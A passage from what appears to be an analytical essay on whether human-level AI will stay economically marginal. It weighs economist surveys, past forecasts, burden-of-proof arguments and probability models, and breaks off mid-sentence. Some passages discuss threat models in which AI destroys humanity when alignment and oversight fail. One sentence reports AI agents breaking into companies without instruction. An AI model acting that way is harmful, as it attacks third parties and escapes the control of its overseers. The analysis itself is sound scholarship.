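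Without assuming any particular scenario, the median economist expected growth of 2.5 per cent a year up to 2030, which is close to the recent rate but higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues used for comparison. Assuming rapid AI progress raised the forecast only to 3.3 per cent. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, American growth last exceeded 3.5 per cent over a ten-year period in 1992–2001. So the median economist expected AI's effect on growth to be roughly marginal in 2030 even if AI surpassed people at most tasks.

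The employment forecasts are less reassuring. The median economist expected a labour force participation rate of 61.5 per cent in 2030 with slow progress and about 59 per cent with rapid progress. That gap is about two thirds of the fall in the first months of the Covid pandemic, but it would last. The annual rate has not been below 60 per cent since the 1960s. The forecast gap grows to about four points by 2050, or some ten million people. Economists expected unemployment of only 6 per cent in the rapid scenario, because people who give up looking for work do not count as unemployed. An effect of this size would probably stand out from ordinary variation, even if economic growth stayed near normal.

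The spread of the forecasts matters as much as the medians. Karger and colleagues combined the economists' answers into one distribution, which reflects both individual uncertainty and disagreement between the economists. In the rapid scenario, it implies a 25 per cent chance that growth up to 2030 will exceed 4.7 per cent and a 10 per cent chance that it will exceed 6.4 per cent. As a group, the economists therefore put the chance of growth above 5 per cent in that scenario, which would clearly not be marginal, between 10 and 25 per cent. They also gave about a one-in-seven chance that fewer than 45 per cent of adults would be in the labour force by 2050.

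The reasons they gave for modest growth included slow adoption, work that still needs people, and shortages of chips and power. They also expected trade wars, climate change, an ageing population and lower immigration to cancel part of the gains. If that happened, growth could look ordinary even though AI had added a great deal to it. Even if AI progressed rapidly, the median economist expected generative AI to assist with only 24 per cent of working hours in 2030, up from about 3 per cent in 2024.

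Slow adoption explains the forecasts for 2030 better than those for 2050. By 2050, firms would have had 20 years to adopt machines that outperform people at nearly everything, yet the median economist expected growth of only 3.5 per cent. Electrification took twice as long to yield its economic benefits, so the forecast is not absurd. But some respondents may not have fully accepted the scenario. Their written answers suggest that those who departed from it mostly assumed slower progress in robotics, which would leave physical work limiting growth. The survey's web page also displayed past growth prominently, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that people may have kept their forecasts too close to it.

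The sample has limitations too. The team contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 147 finished the survey and 121 met all the criteria. The team invited Nobel laureates and other famous economists, but only two of them took part. Karger and colleagues adjusted the economists' results for experience and region, but they could not adjust for the fact that people willing to spend a day on AI forecasts may think differently about AI. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) raise a similar objection to an older survey that Bostrom used in *Superintelligence*. Only 31 per cent of the people contacted for that survey replied, and about two thirds of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had organised.

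A second sample gave similar results for economists. In February 2026 the institute put a shorter version of the survey to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly questions several hundred experts. The median economist on that panel gave rapid progress a probability of 20 per cent, twice the median in the main survey, but forecast growth of only 3.0 per cent up to 2030 if it happened. The panel's 51 computer scientists expected a much larger effect, with a median forecast of 5 per cent and a quarter of them expecting more than 9. A reader who consulted only the economists would therefore conclude that very capable AI would probably be marginal, at least for growth, while one who consulted only the computer scientists would conclude the opposite.

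### Whether experts disagree about AI or about its effects

In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham argued that people who make different forecasts of AI's economic effects mainly disagree about how good AI will become. Karger and colleagues concluded the opposite, that forecasters mainly disagree about the effects a given level of capability would have. For example, two economists might both expect growth of 3 per cent with rapid AI progress and 2 per cent without it, but one thinks rapid progress has a 10 per cent chance and the other thinks it has a 90 per cent chance. Their overall forecasts, 2.1 and 2.9 per cent, differ only because they disagree about capability. If they agree on the chance of rapid progress, but one expects it to bring growth of 3 per cent and the other expects 8 per cent, they disagree about its effects.

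For the economists' growth forecasts up to 2030, disagreement about AI's effects accounted for 16 per cent of the total variance, and disagreement about its capability for only 0.3 per cent. The remaining 84 per cent or so came from each economist's uncertainty about their own forecasts.

The calculation understates disagreement about capability because it treats slow and moderate progress as a single scenario, and the economists disagreed widely about which of the two to expect. But their median growth forecasts for the two were close, at 2.0 and 2.6 per cent, so separating them would shift only about two percentage points of the variance. A more serious problem is that two people could imagine very different machines when they read the rapid scenario, and so seem to disagree about effects when they really disagreed about capability. Karger and colleagues think this rarely happened, because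 the written answers described broadly similar machines. But they grant that the survey may have missed the people with the most extreme expectations of AI, so Cunningham could still be right about the wider debate.

Fisher and Severini reach a related conclusion by examining the arguments instead of the numbers. They attribute much of the dispute over whether AI will transform society to different views of history, including different views on whether technical progress speeds up without limit or eventually levels off. Technical expertise does not settle that question. An AI researcher is a good source on what systems will soon be able to do, but has no special knowledge of how quickly hospitals or ministries will change.

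### How forecasts of AI's abilities have turned out

Recent forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly been too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median AI specialist expected it in 2030. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. In 2026 the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

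Sarma and colleagues report that in 2025 a quarter of the institute's expert panel gave AI at most a 30 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, was proved in November 2026, 14 years before the deadline. Whether that counts as AI solving it depends on how much credit one gives to the people who steered Claude. The proof makes the slow scenario in Karger and colleagues' survey look out of date for mathematics, though not for robots.

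Experts have also moved their forecasts to earlier dates. AI specialists surveyed in 2022 gave a median date of 2060 for machines that outperform people at every task, and those surveyed a year later gave 2047. On Metaculus, the median date for a less demanding kind of general AI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. These revisions show that forecasters now think their earlier dates were too late, but nobody can yet check whether the new ones are more accurate. Sarma and colleagues also cite an older study, based on limited data, which found that forecasters tended to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they made the forecast.

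The best-known successful forecast is Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of where AI might go, published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He foresaw training runs that cost $100 million and sweeping American controls on chip exports. He was less accurate about society. In his story, AI-driven propaganda and censorship had split the internet into separate territories for rival ideologies by 2026, and nothing on that scale has happened. This is only one author's story, and people remember it largely because so much of the technology turned out as he described. Still, it shows that someone can predict technology well and be much worse at predicting how people will respond to it.

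Mistakes about capability matter for an overall forecast of AI's impact, because if capable AI arrives sooner than economists expect, its effects can begin sooner too. They matter much less for the survey's conditional forecasts, because respondents had to take the capability as given. An economist whose forecast for the Olympiad medal was wrong by ten years may still be right about how long an insurer takes to reorganise.

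The two kinds of error could still have a common cause. A person who expects the future to resemble the recent past may underestimate both the next model and the speed at which firms adopt it. Adoption forecasts have been too low before. Fisher and Severini recall that in 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted a standard growth curve to the spread of the internet and expected use to level off at about 72 per cent. In the United States it is now about 92 per cent. Hinton's forecast about radiologists was wrong in the other direction. Testing for a common cause would require checking whether the same people tend to make both kinds of error, and in the same direction. Karger and colleagues' data will allow that check in 2030, when their main questions about capability, growth and employment can all be scored.

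### Famous dismissals and failed promises

People who expect large effects from AI often quote confident experts who were wrong about earlier technologies. In 1901 the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that a machine able to carry even one man through the air at will would need some new metal or new force. The Wright brothers flew two years later. They also often quote Rutherford's remark about atomic energy and the economist Paul Krugman's 1998 prediction that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine.

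Sceptics can in turn list forecasts that overestimated the pace of progress. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. The list also includes Hinton's advice about radiologists and Ford's promise, also from 2016, of driverless cars for taxi services by 2021. Fisher and Severini cite a much older example. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and expected technical progress to become almost infinitely fast by 2025 at the latest.

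Most of these cases are about whether a machine would work. Newcomb, Rutherford and Simon did not estimate how an economy would respond once it did. Krugman's forecast is the closest match to the slow-change and small-effect views, because the internet already existed when he made it. How wrong he was depends partly on the measure. The internet transformed shopping, news and work, but Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that the computer boom of the late 1990s raised total factor productivity growth by only about 0.65 percentage points a year. Judged by growth alone, one could call that marginal. Hinton's forecast is the closest match on the other side, because the software improved but the effect he expected on jobs never came.

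Examples like these show that confident experts can be wrong, but even a much longer list would not show how often. Suppose experts confidently dismissed 1,000 proposed technologies and were wrong about 50. A writer could fill a page with the ten most embarrassing cases, and the page would look the same if the experts had been wrong about 500. The 950 correct dismissals, of things like household helicopters and cities under the sea, make dull reading, so people rarely collect them. Lists of failed promises are skewed in the same way, because people soon forget the predictions about technologies that arrived on time.

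To get a fair sample, a researcher would have to choose the forecasts before looking at the outcomes. They might take every forecast about a new technology in certain journals and official reports between 1950 and 2000, keep those with a deadline and a measurable result, and have people score them without knowing who made them. The researcher would need to score forecasts of ability, use and effect separately, and to count technologies as well as forecasts, because 200 economists who were wrong about the internet made much the same mistake.

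Even then, few cases would resemble human-level AI. Suppose that a historian found ten earlier general-purpose technologies and that nine took more than ten years to have a noticeable effect. By the usual statistical method, the true share of slow technologies could be from about 55 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. A slow effect from AI would then be probable but not certain. Even this conclusion assumes that AI belongs with the other ten, which people who expect rapid change deny.

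### How much weight a confident expert deserves

Experts become reliable when they make many similar judgements and soon find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster gets a result every morning, but nobody has seen a human-level AI enter an economy, and the first results may take ten years. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has no resolved forecasts of human-level AI that would show how far to trust any forecaster.

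Experts' forecasting records in other subjects are discouraging. Philip Tetlock, who co-wrote the 2026 survey, collected forecasts from 284 specialists in politics and economics over about two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he reported that on average they did no better than simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. His later research identified superforecasters, who were consistently more accurate, but mostly on questions that were resolved within about a year. That skill may not carry over to questions about the distant future. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters and specialists discussed the dangers of AI for months and still disagreed substantially.

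Direct experience can mislead people as well. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 METR trial in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer to finish tasks with AI tools than without them, but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. If skilled people can misjudge how AI affected a few hours of their own work, their impressions are a poor guide to its effect on a country over ten years.

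Expert opinion is still evidence. Suppose someone puts the chance that human-level AI becomes a major force within ten years of its arrival at 50 per cent, and then hears a respected economist dismiss the idea. How far the estimate should fall depends on how much more likely such economists are to dismiss the idea if it is false than if it is true. If they are twice as likely, the estimate should fall to 33 per cent. If they are ten times as likely, it should fall to 9 per cent, but only a long record of success on similar questions could justify a ratio that high, and no such record exists. A second economist who reasons from the same history of electricity and computers adds little, because both will be wrong if that history is a poor guide.

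Confident forecasts of large effects deserve the same caution. In 2025 Amodei suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20 per cent within five years. He knows more than almost anyone about what the next models will do, but he has no better record of forecasting labour markets than the economists, and his company benefits when investors expect AI to replace much human labour.

The survey is therefore most useful when one reads the economists' ranges as well as their medians. The median economist's range for growth in the late 2040s, after rapid progress in AI, is 1 to 7 per cent a year. At 1 per cent, AI might have added nothing noticeable to growth, while at 7 per cent the economy would double about every ten years.

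## Who has to prove what

Nobody has a forecasting record good enough to settle the matter, so each side often assigns the burden of proof to the other. Sceptics ask for evidence that AI will transform anything, while people who expect a transformation ask how anyone can be sure it won't. Both demands can be fair, depending on what the other person has claimed.

### Assertion, denial and doubt

The evidential burden of proof is the duty to give reasons for a claim before others have to accept it. The philosopher Douglas Walton distinguished between two kinds of dispute. In the first, two people defend opposite claims, and each must support their own. In the second, one person defends a claim that the other only doubts. The doubter doesn't have to prove anything, but should ask good questions and point out gaps.

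Someone who says that human-level AI will transform the economy within ten years is making a claim, and so is someone who says it won't. Someone who says "I don't know" is making neither claim. Moving from doubt to denial without new evidence, as in "nobody has shown that AI will matter soon, so it won't", is what philosophers call an argument from ignorance. This can be a mistake, but Walton thought it could be reasonable after a search that would probably have found the thing if it existed. For example, a clear scan from a good machine is evidence that a patient has no tumour. Similarly, ordinary growth figures up to 2026 are evidence that the AI of those years did not transform the economy. They are much weaker evidence about human-level systems, which firms have not yet had the chance to use.

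A single sentence can mix doubt with denial. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2024 interview in which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". "Speculative" expresses doubt, since it means only that the evidence is thin, but "very unlikely" is an estimate and needs support. In support, Mitchell said she did not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, a view many researchers dispute.

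Swoboda and colleagues found hardly any scholarly work that sets out the sceptics' case rigorously, although newspapers and blogs often repeat it. They reconstructed three popular arguments as lists of premises. One is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as biased algorithms. Even if that were true, it would affect only what people should discuss, not how likely AI is to have large effects.

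### The case against those who predict great change

People who predict great change have to explain why AI will do what earlier inventions did not. Most technologies spread slowly, and even electricity and computers left America's long-run growth rate unchanged. A forecaster who knew only this record would think it unlikely that any given new invention would break the pattern within ten years.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad makes a stricter version of this argument. He places an "evidential burden" on people who think that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He relies on the rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and defines an extraordinary claim as one with a low probability before anyone looks at the specific evidence. Suppose someone gives a 1 per cent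 probability to growth exceeding 5 per cent a year, and then sees evidence that is 20 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds go from 1:99 to 20:99, so the probability rises to only 17 per cent. To raise it to 50 per cent, the evidence would have to be 99 times as likely if the claim is true.

Thorstad considers the claim extraordinary because of the growth it assumes. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to increase a thousandfold. In a model from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, it doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Growth that starts this way usually slows. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. It is now a little over eight billion, and in 2019 the United Nations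 expected it to level off at about 11 billion.

Research tends to slow down as well. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Thorstad compares this to fishing in a pond where people catch the easy fish first. More intelligent researchers would still face this problem, so he doesn't expect AI researchers to avoid it.

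His evidence about computing is less convincing. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, where exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in performance. But whether an improvement looks linear depends on the scale. In chess, a player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent has odds of about ten to one, so when a player's rating rises linearly, the odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially. This problem affects both sides. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, the best-known philosophical defence of the hypothesis, concedes that for any measure on which intelligence explodes, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it does not. Money, jobs and successful break-ins are therefore better measures of AI's effects than intelligence.

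Thorstad makes a strong case that nobody should assume an intelligence explosion. But he grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, and he sets aside weaker claims about the economy, which he says "merit serious consideration". Someone who predicts only an effect such as growth of 5 per cent a year or one very destructive cyberattack has a lighter burden of proof, because either would require far less than a machine a thousand times as intelligent as a person.

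In a July 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that estimates of the probability that AI will destroy humanity are too unreliable to inform policy, and called such estimation "pseudo-quantification". This is a fair complaint about precise figures that come without a method, but it doesn't support a confident denial, because if nobody can estimate the probability, nobody knows that it is small. Narayanan and Kapoor also make a sweeping negative claim in the subtitle of their May 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*: "There is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden ...". Their account of slow adoption is a good reason to believe this about most of the economy, but not about computer security, where they agree that attackers can skip that slow process.

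### The case against those who confidently predict marginality

Confident predictions that AI will stay marginal can also require strong evidence. Suppose someone estimates from the history of technology that human-level AI has a 70 per cent chance of being marginal for ten years. To become 99 per cent sure, that person needs new evidence that is about 42 times as likely if AI will be marginal as if it won't. The record of past technologies doesn't count as new evidence, because the person already used it to arrive at 70 per cent.

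Evidence that strong is also hard to find for systems without precedent. Human-level AI would be the first technology that people could both copy as software and employ as a colleague, and it might improve its own design. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, warned that the greatest danger of AI is that people wrongly believe they already understand it. Both sceptics who are sure of AI's limits and enthusiasts who are sure of its powers could be making this mistake.

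The Alignment Forum page *Giant cheesecake fallacy* quotes Yudkowsky mocking an error made by enthusiasts. In his parody, someone reasons that because a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. That person infers what will happen from what a machine could do, without considering whether anyone would want it. People who predict great change therefore have to say who would use each new ability and why. This is easy for cyberattacks, since criminals want money and states want secrets, but it is harder to say why a hospital board would hand its decisions to a machine.

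Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that several paths lead to machines far more intelligent than people, and that having several paths should make us more confident that at least one will work. This is true if each path has a reasonable chance. Thorstad examined Bostrom's reasons for expecting rapid improvement and found several plausible but over-interpreted. For example, the first computer copy of a human brain might be easy to speed up, but Bostrom himself accepts that such improvements could soon bring diminishing returns.

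Chalmers gives the clearest account of what each side must show. He defines AI as a system at least as intelligent as an average person, which is a lower bar than human-level AI as defined here. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++ is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that AI will arrive before long, AI+ soon after, and AI++ soon after that, in each case "absent defeaters".

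Rationally Speaking (2009), a philosophy blog reporting on an early talk by Chalmers, took "absent defeaters" to mean "absent anything that may get in the way". The argument would then be almost empty, because it would predict superintelligence unless something prevented it. Chalmers explicitly rejects that meaning in the published paper. He defines a defeater as something, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest, that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. If they lack that ability, because the science is too hard or the returns shrink too fast, one of his premises is false.

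He divides the possible obstacles into three groups:

- *Structural obstacles*: more intelligent systems cannot keep producing systems that are more intelligent still.
- *Correlation obstacles*: one ability, such as programming, explodes, but abilities that people care about more, such as solving scientific or social problems, do not grow with it.
- *Manifestation obstacles*: the ability exists, but a defeater stops anyone from using it.

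Chalmers concludes that opponents must say which obstacle they expect, and that proponents must show that none will stop the process. This division is sensible, but he does less well at meeting his own side's burden. He mainly assumes that any increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In support, he mentions that Alan Turing's design abilities differed only slightly from an average person's, yet Turing helped produce the computer and the average person produced nothing important. As Thorstad points out, this is a single example from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and it is far from obvious that the difference between Turing and an average person was small.

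Chalmers's timetable is also loose, since he uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Prinz (2013), in a reply to Chalmers, notes that on these terms nobody alive today would see AI++, and that its probability depends on how probable the defeaters are. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within 30 years, which now looks cautious. Even if his argument is sound, it gives no reason to expect a major effect within any particular decade.

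Slow adoption by hospitals and insurers would not stop AI from designing better AI, so it is not one of Chalmers's obstacles to an intelligence explosion. Someone who accepts his whole argument can therefore still expect ordinary growth for years. Refuting his argument would not show that AI will remain marginal, because millions of systems only as good as skilled people could have large effects without an intelligence explosion.

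### Three reference classes

Much of the disagreement about starting probabilities comes from the choice of reference class, the set of past cases considered comparable. Sceptics usually compare human-level AI to new technologies, but one could also compare it to the arrival of new workers or of human intelligence.

AI resembles earlier new technologies in that companies build and sell it, governments regulate it, and customers have to work out what to do with it. There are many past cases, and most support the view that economic effects take longer than ten years. But no earlier technology could do the planning and training that its own adoption required. Some technologies also had fast effects, though economists tend to leave them out. Less than seven years after the discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938, two atomic bombs had destroyed two cities and altered the military balance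 between states. Electricity is therefore a reasonable comparison for AI's effect on growth but a poor one for its effect on security.

New workers are a better comparison for systems that take instructions and do whole jobs. In 1980 some 125,000 people left the Cuban port of Mariel for the United States, and Miami's workforce grew by about 7 per cent within months. The economist David Card found almost no effect on the wages or unemployment of other workers, although later researchers have disputed this for men who had not finished school. By that standard, the first human-level AI might have little effect on employment. On the assumptions used earlier for copying, one company's chips might do the work of between 610,000 and 6.1 million people. Even the higher figure is under 4 per cent of an American workforce of about 170 million.

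The comparison soon fails, however, because immigrants rent homes and buy food, which creates work for others, while an AI system's only expenses are chips and power. The number of AI systems could also grow much faster. If the company added chips as fast as the world's stock of AI computing has been growing, about 3.3 times a year, even the lower figure would exceed 70 million within four years. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, borrow the word "supernumerosity" for a world with millions of human-level AI systems. They think such systems could threaten humanity without being superintelligent, if people put them in charge of much of the economy and many weapons.

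The arrival of human intelligence is the most dramatic comparison and the hardest to use. People are not much stronger than other apes, yet the survival of gorillas now depends mostly on human decisions. Bostrom and others take this as a warning about machines that are more intelligent than people. But it is a single case, and the change was slow. Our species is about 300,000 years old and began farming only about 12,000 years ago. AI would not have to repeat that history, since it starts with what people have already written down. However, people design AI systems and can pass laws about them, while gorillas never had any such control over humans.

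Chalmers draws a more modest conclusion from the same history. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. This is a good reason to think human-level AI is possible, but it has no bearing on how quickly such AI would change an economy. The comparison also suits superintelligence better than human-level AI, which would by definition be about as capable as people.

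None of the classes fits well enough to exclude the others, so a careful forecaster would give some weight to each. Suppose the chance of a major effect within ten years is 10 per cent if AI resembles past technologies, 50 per cent if it resembles new workers, and 80 per cent if it resembles the arrival of human intelligence. Someone who gives these classes weights of 70, 25 and 5 per cent gets an overall chance of 23.5 per cent. Someone who gives them weights of 30, 50 and 20 per cent gets 44 per cent. The inputs are guesses, but these two people could still disagree even if they agreed on every fact in the history of technology. To get below 5 per cent, a forecaster would have to be almost certain that AI belongs with past technologies, and also think that fewer than one in 20 of those had a major effect within ten years.

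### Routes and steps

Reference classes give a starting probability. Another method is to list the ways in which AI could become a major force and estimate each one. The earlier sections suggest at least five such routes: new firms that build themselves around AI, capable robots, self-sustaining AI research, a very destructive attack, and the gradual transfer of major decisions to machines. Suppose that each has only a 5 per cent chance of opening within ten years and that they are independent. The chance that none opens is:

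0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

A person who thinks each route is very unlikely, at 5 per cent, should therefore still see nearly a one-in-four chance that AI becomes a major force. To be 95 per cent sure that none opens, they would have to put each at about 1 per cent, which is hard to defend for some routes. After the break-ins of July 2026, even 5 per cent looks low for a very destructive cyberattack within ten years. If that route had a 30 per cent chance and the others stayed at 5 per cent, the chance that none opens would fall to 57 per cent.

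The same arithmetic counts against detailed stories of transformation. Suppose that in one such story AI has to reach human level soon, become cheap to run, win over customers, satisfy regulators and get past the weak links in production. If each step has an 80 per cent chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is:

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

The story of how AI becomes a major force is unlikely as a whole, even though each of its steps is likely. But if it turned out to be wrong, that would not make AI marginal, because AI could still become a major force in another way.

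Both results change if the events have a common cause. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that AI turns out far more capable than expected, and that each route has a 32 per cent chance of opening if it does and a 2 per cent chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of each route opening is still 5 per cent, but the routes now tend to open together. For the steps, suppose that the storyteller's general view of AI is equally likely to be right or wrong, and that each step has a 95 per cent chance if the view is right and a 65 per cent chance if it is wrong.

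| | Independent | With the common cause | All or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that none of five routes opens (5% each) | 77% | 83% | 95% |
| Chance that all five steps happen (80% each) | 33% | 44% | 80% |

A common cause therefore makes both a marginal outcome and a full transformation more likely than multiplying the separate probabilities would suggest, but it cannot justify complete confidence in either. If any one route has a 5 per cent chance, the chance that AI stays marginal is at most 95 per cent, however the routes are related.

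The results also depend on how people divide up the future. If a sceptic splits each of the five steps in two and gives all ten an 80 per cent chance, the story's probability drops from 33 to 11 per cent, even though each half-step should have received about 89 per cent. An enthusiast can make the opposite mistake by listing ten routes at 5 per cent each when some are parts of the same route. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler showed in 1994 how easily this happens. People put the chance that a random death had a natural cause at 58 per cent, but their separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73 per cent.

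Cappelen and colleagues provide a worked example, though their subject is survival over thousands of years. They name four ways humanity might survive AI. In a *technical plateau*, scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a *cultural plateau*, people ban the research. With *alignment*, AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity. With *oversight*, people reliably detect and disable any system whose goals would lead it to destroy humanity. AI destroys humanity only if all four of these layers of protection fail.

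For each of five imaginary forecasters, the overall chance of failure is the product of the chances that each layer fails, assuming the previous layers have already failed. The table also includes the chance that extremely powerful AI appears at all, which comes from the plateau layers.

| Forecaster | Chance that each layer works (technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment, oversight) | Extremely powerful AI appears | AI destroys humanity |
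|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 25% | 6% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 72% | 22% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 67% | 48% |
| Pessimist | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 81% | 66% |

Differences at each layer multiply, so the pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. (The optimist's chance of *survival* is only about three times the pessimist's, not 6,561 times, as Cappelen and colleagues write.) They conclude that the chance of destruction is significant, at least 5 per cent or so, and consider the strong optimist's confidence unreasonable because each layer faces serious difficulties. A ban, for example, would need rival countries to cooperate for a very long time. When Chalmers discussed the idea with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they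 agreed that the American government would not stop the research, because a foreign power might then succeed first.

Asking how each layer would work once the others have failed handles common causes well. If science and politics had both failed to slow AI down, researchers would probably have had little time to work on alignment, so alignment's chance of success should be lower than if AI had been slowed. But the choice of layers still affects the answer. Cappelen and colleagues allow readers to add other ways to survive, and a fifth layer with a 50 per cent chance of working would halve every figure in the last column.

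Cappelen and colleagues also write that starting from survival "puts the burden of proof on risk-skeptics". That burden falls only on sceptics who claim that humanity will survive. Anyone who claims that the chance of destruction is at least 5 per cent also has a burden, which Cappelen and colleagues try to meet by describing the difficulties for each layer of protection. The arithmetic is the same whether they list four protections or four failures.

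The table also shows that humanity's survival does not imply that AI remains marginal. The moderate optimist gives humanity a 94 per cent chance of surviving, but sees a one-in-four chance that extremely powerful AI will appear. In most of the futures where it does appear, people survive alongside machines that could have destroyed them, and such machines would not be marginal.

### Which confident claims have enough support

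For AI to remain marginal, it must have no outstanding effect on growth, employment, security or the control of major decisions. If these four outcomes were independent, a person would need to be about 84 per cent sure of each to think it more likely than not that all four will hold. To be 95 per cent sure of all four, they would need to be nearly 99 per cent sure of each. The outcomes are related, so the true requirements are somewhat lower, but a sceptic who has argued only about growth still has to make the case for the other three.

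The claim that human-level AI *could* stay marginal for ten years is well supported, because it requires only one plausible way for that to happen, and slow adoption combined with a lack of capable robots is one. The claim that it *probably will* is defensible for economic growth, where the history of technology and most economists' forecasts support it, but it is much less secure for all four measures together. Slow adoption, weak links and a ceiling on intelligence don't support the claim that AI *cannot* become a major force in that time, because each leaves at least one route open. The claim that human-level AI is bound to transform the economy within ten years is no better supported, because anyone who makes it has to be nearly sure of every step, including how regulators and customers will respond.

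Some narrower predictions deserve confidence. If human-level AI appeared in 2030, nobody would know by 2032 how a drug it designed affects people over five years, because no patient could have taken it for that long. Most countries would probably still require a licensed doctor to prescribe the drug in 2036, because such laws change slowly and doctors have reasons to defend them. On the side of large effects, it is already certain that AI agents can break into companies without being instructed to. These claims have strong support because each concerns a process that people can observe and specify, whereas "AI will stay marginal" and "AI will change everything" each cover dozens of such processes.

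## How much proof is needed before acting

A government can decide what to do about AI without settling whether AI will stay marginal. The evidential burden of proof concerns what people should believe, while the burden of proof for action also depends on how much harm would come from acting needlessly or failing to act. Most homeowners think a fire this year is very unlikely but still buy a smoke alarm, because an alarm costs almost nothing compared with a house. The same people might accept that the river will probably flood their street one day but refuse to pay to move the whole town.

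### A threshold for acting

Take a measure that costs *C* and guards against a harm that would cost *L*. Let *r* be the share of that loss the measure would avert, and let *p* now stand for the probability of the harm if nobody acts. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *pL*. Acting costs *C* for certain and leaves an expected loss of *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when:

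p > C/(rL)

If *C* is 1, *L* is 100 and *r* is 0.3, the threshold is 1/30, or about 3.3 per cent. Someone who is 95 per cent sure that the harm won't happen should still support the measure. If a measure with the same effect cost 50, the threshold would be 167 per cent. The measure would then be a mistake even if the harm were certain, because it would cost 50 to save 30.

A person who gives AI a 10 per cent chance of becoming a major force, and thinks a quarter of those cases would bring the harm in question, puts *p* at 2.5 per cent and should reject even the cheap measure. Nobody can estimate such probabilities precisely, but people only need to know which side of the threshold they are on. A range of 5 to 40 per cent justifies the cheap measure, while a range of 0.1 to 20 per cent does not settle the decision because it includes values on both sides of the threshold. *r* is just as uncertain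 and gets less attention. If the cheap measure averted 3 per cent of the loss instead of 30, its threshold would rise to 33 per cent.

### What the rule leaves out

The harm a measure does is easy to overlook, but it counts towards the total cost along with the cost of running the measure. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, Winter and Bullock (2026) give the example of nuclear power. They think regulation has kept nuclear energy expensive, and that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that cheaper nuclear energy would have prevented. If an AI rule costs 1 to administer but also delays medicines worth 4, *C* is 5 and the threshold rises from 3.3 to about 17 per cent.

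The rule also treats a loss of 100 as a hundred times as bad as a loss of 1. But extinction, unlike a recession, is permanent, and some scholars treat it as an infinite loss. The threshold then falls to zero, and any measure that reduces the risk at all is justified, whatever it requires us to give up. Winter and Bullock call this argument theoretically sound but see no obvious lesson in it for AI policy. If democracies restricted AI, authoritarian states would almost certainly continue the research, so the risk might not fall. Powerful AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. In that case *r* could be negative, and an infinite loss would count against restricting AI.

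Waiting can be valuable too, because better evidence may arrive. Suppose a danger has a 40 per cent chance of being real and would cause a loss of 100, and a measure costing 20 would prevent 60 of that loss. Acting now has an expected gain of 4 (0.4 × 60 − 20). If a year of research would show for certain whether the danger is real, a government that waits pays the 20 only if it is, and its expected gain is 16 (0.4 × (60 − 20)).

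This assumes that the harm doesn't come during the year of waiting. Acting at once would be better if a real danger had more than a 75 per cent chance of striking within that year. If the measure cost only 1, a chance of about 2.5 per cent would be enough. The value of information is therefore a good reason to delay a measure only when the measure is expensive.

### When a restriction needs a stronger case

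Narayanan and Kapoor prefer a standard without numbers. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call a government measure "extraordinary" to the extent that it has three features:

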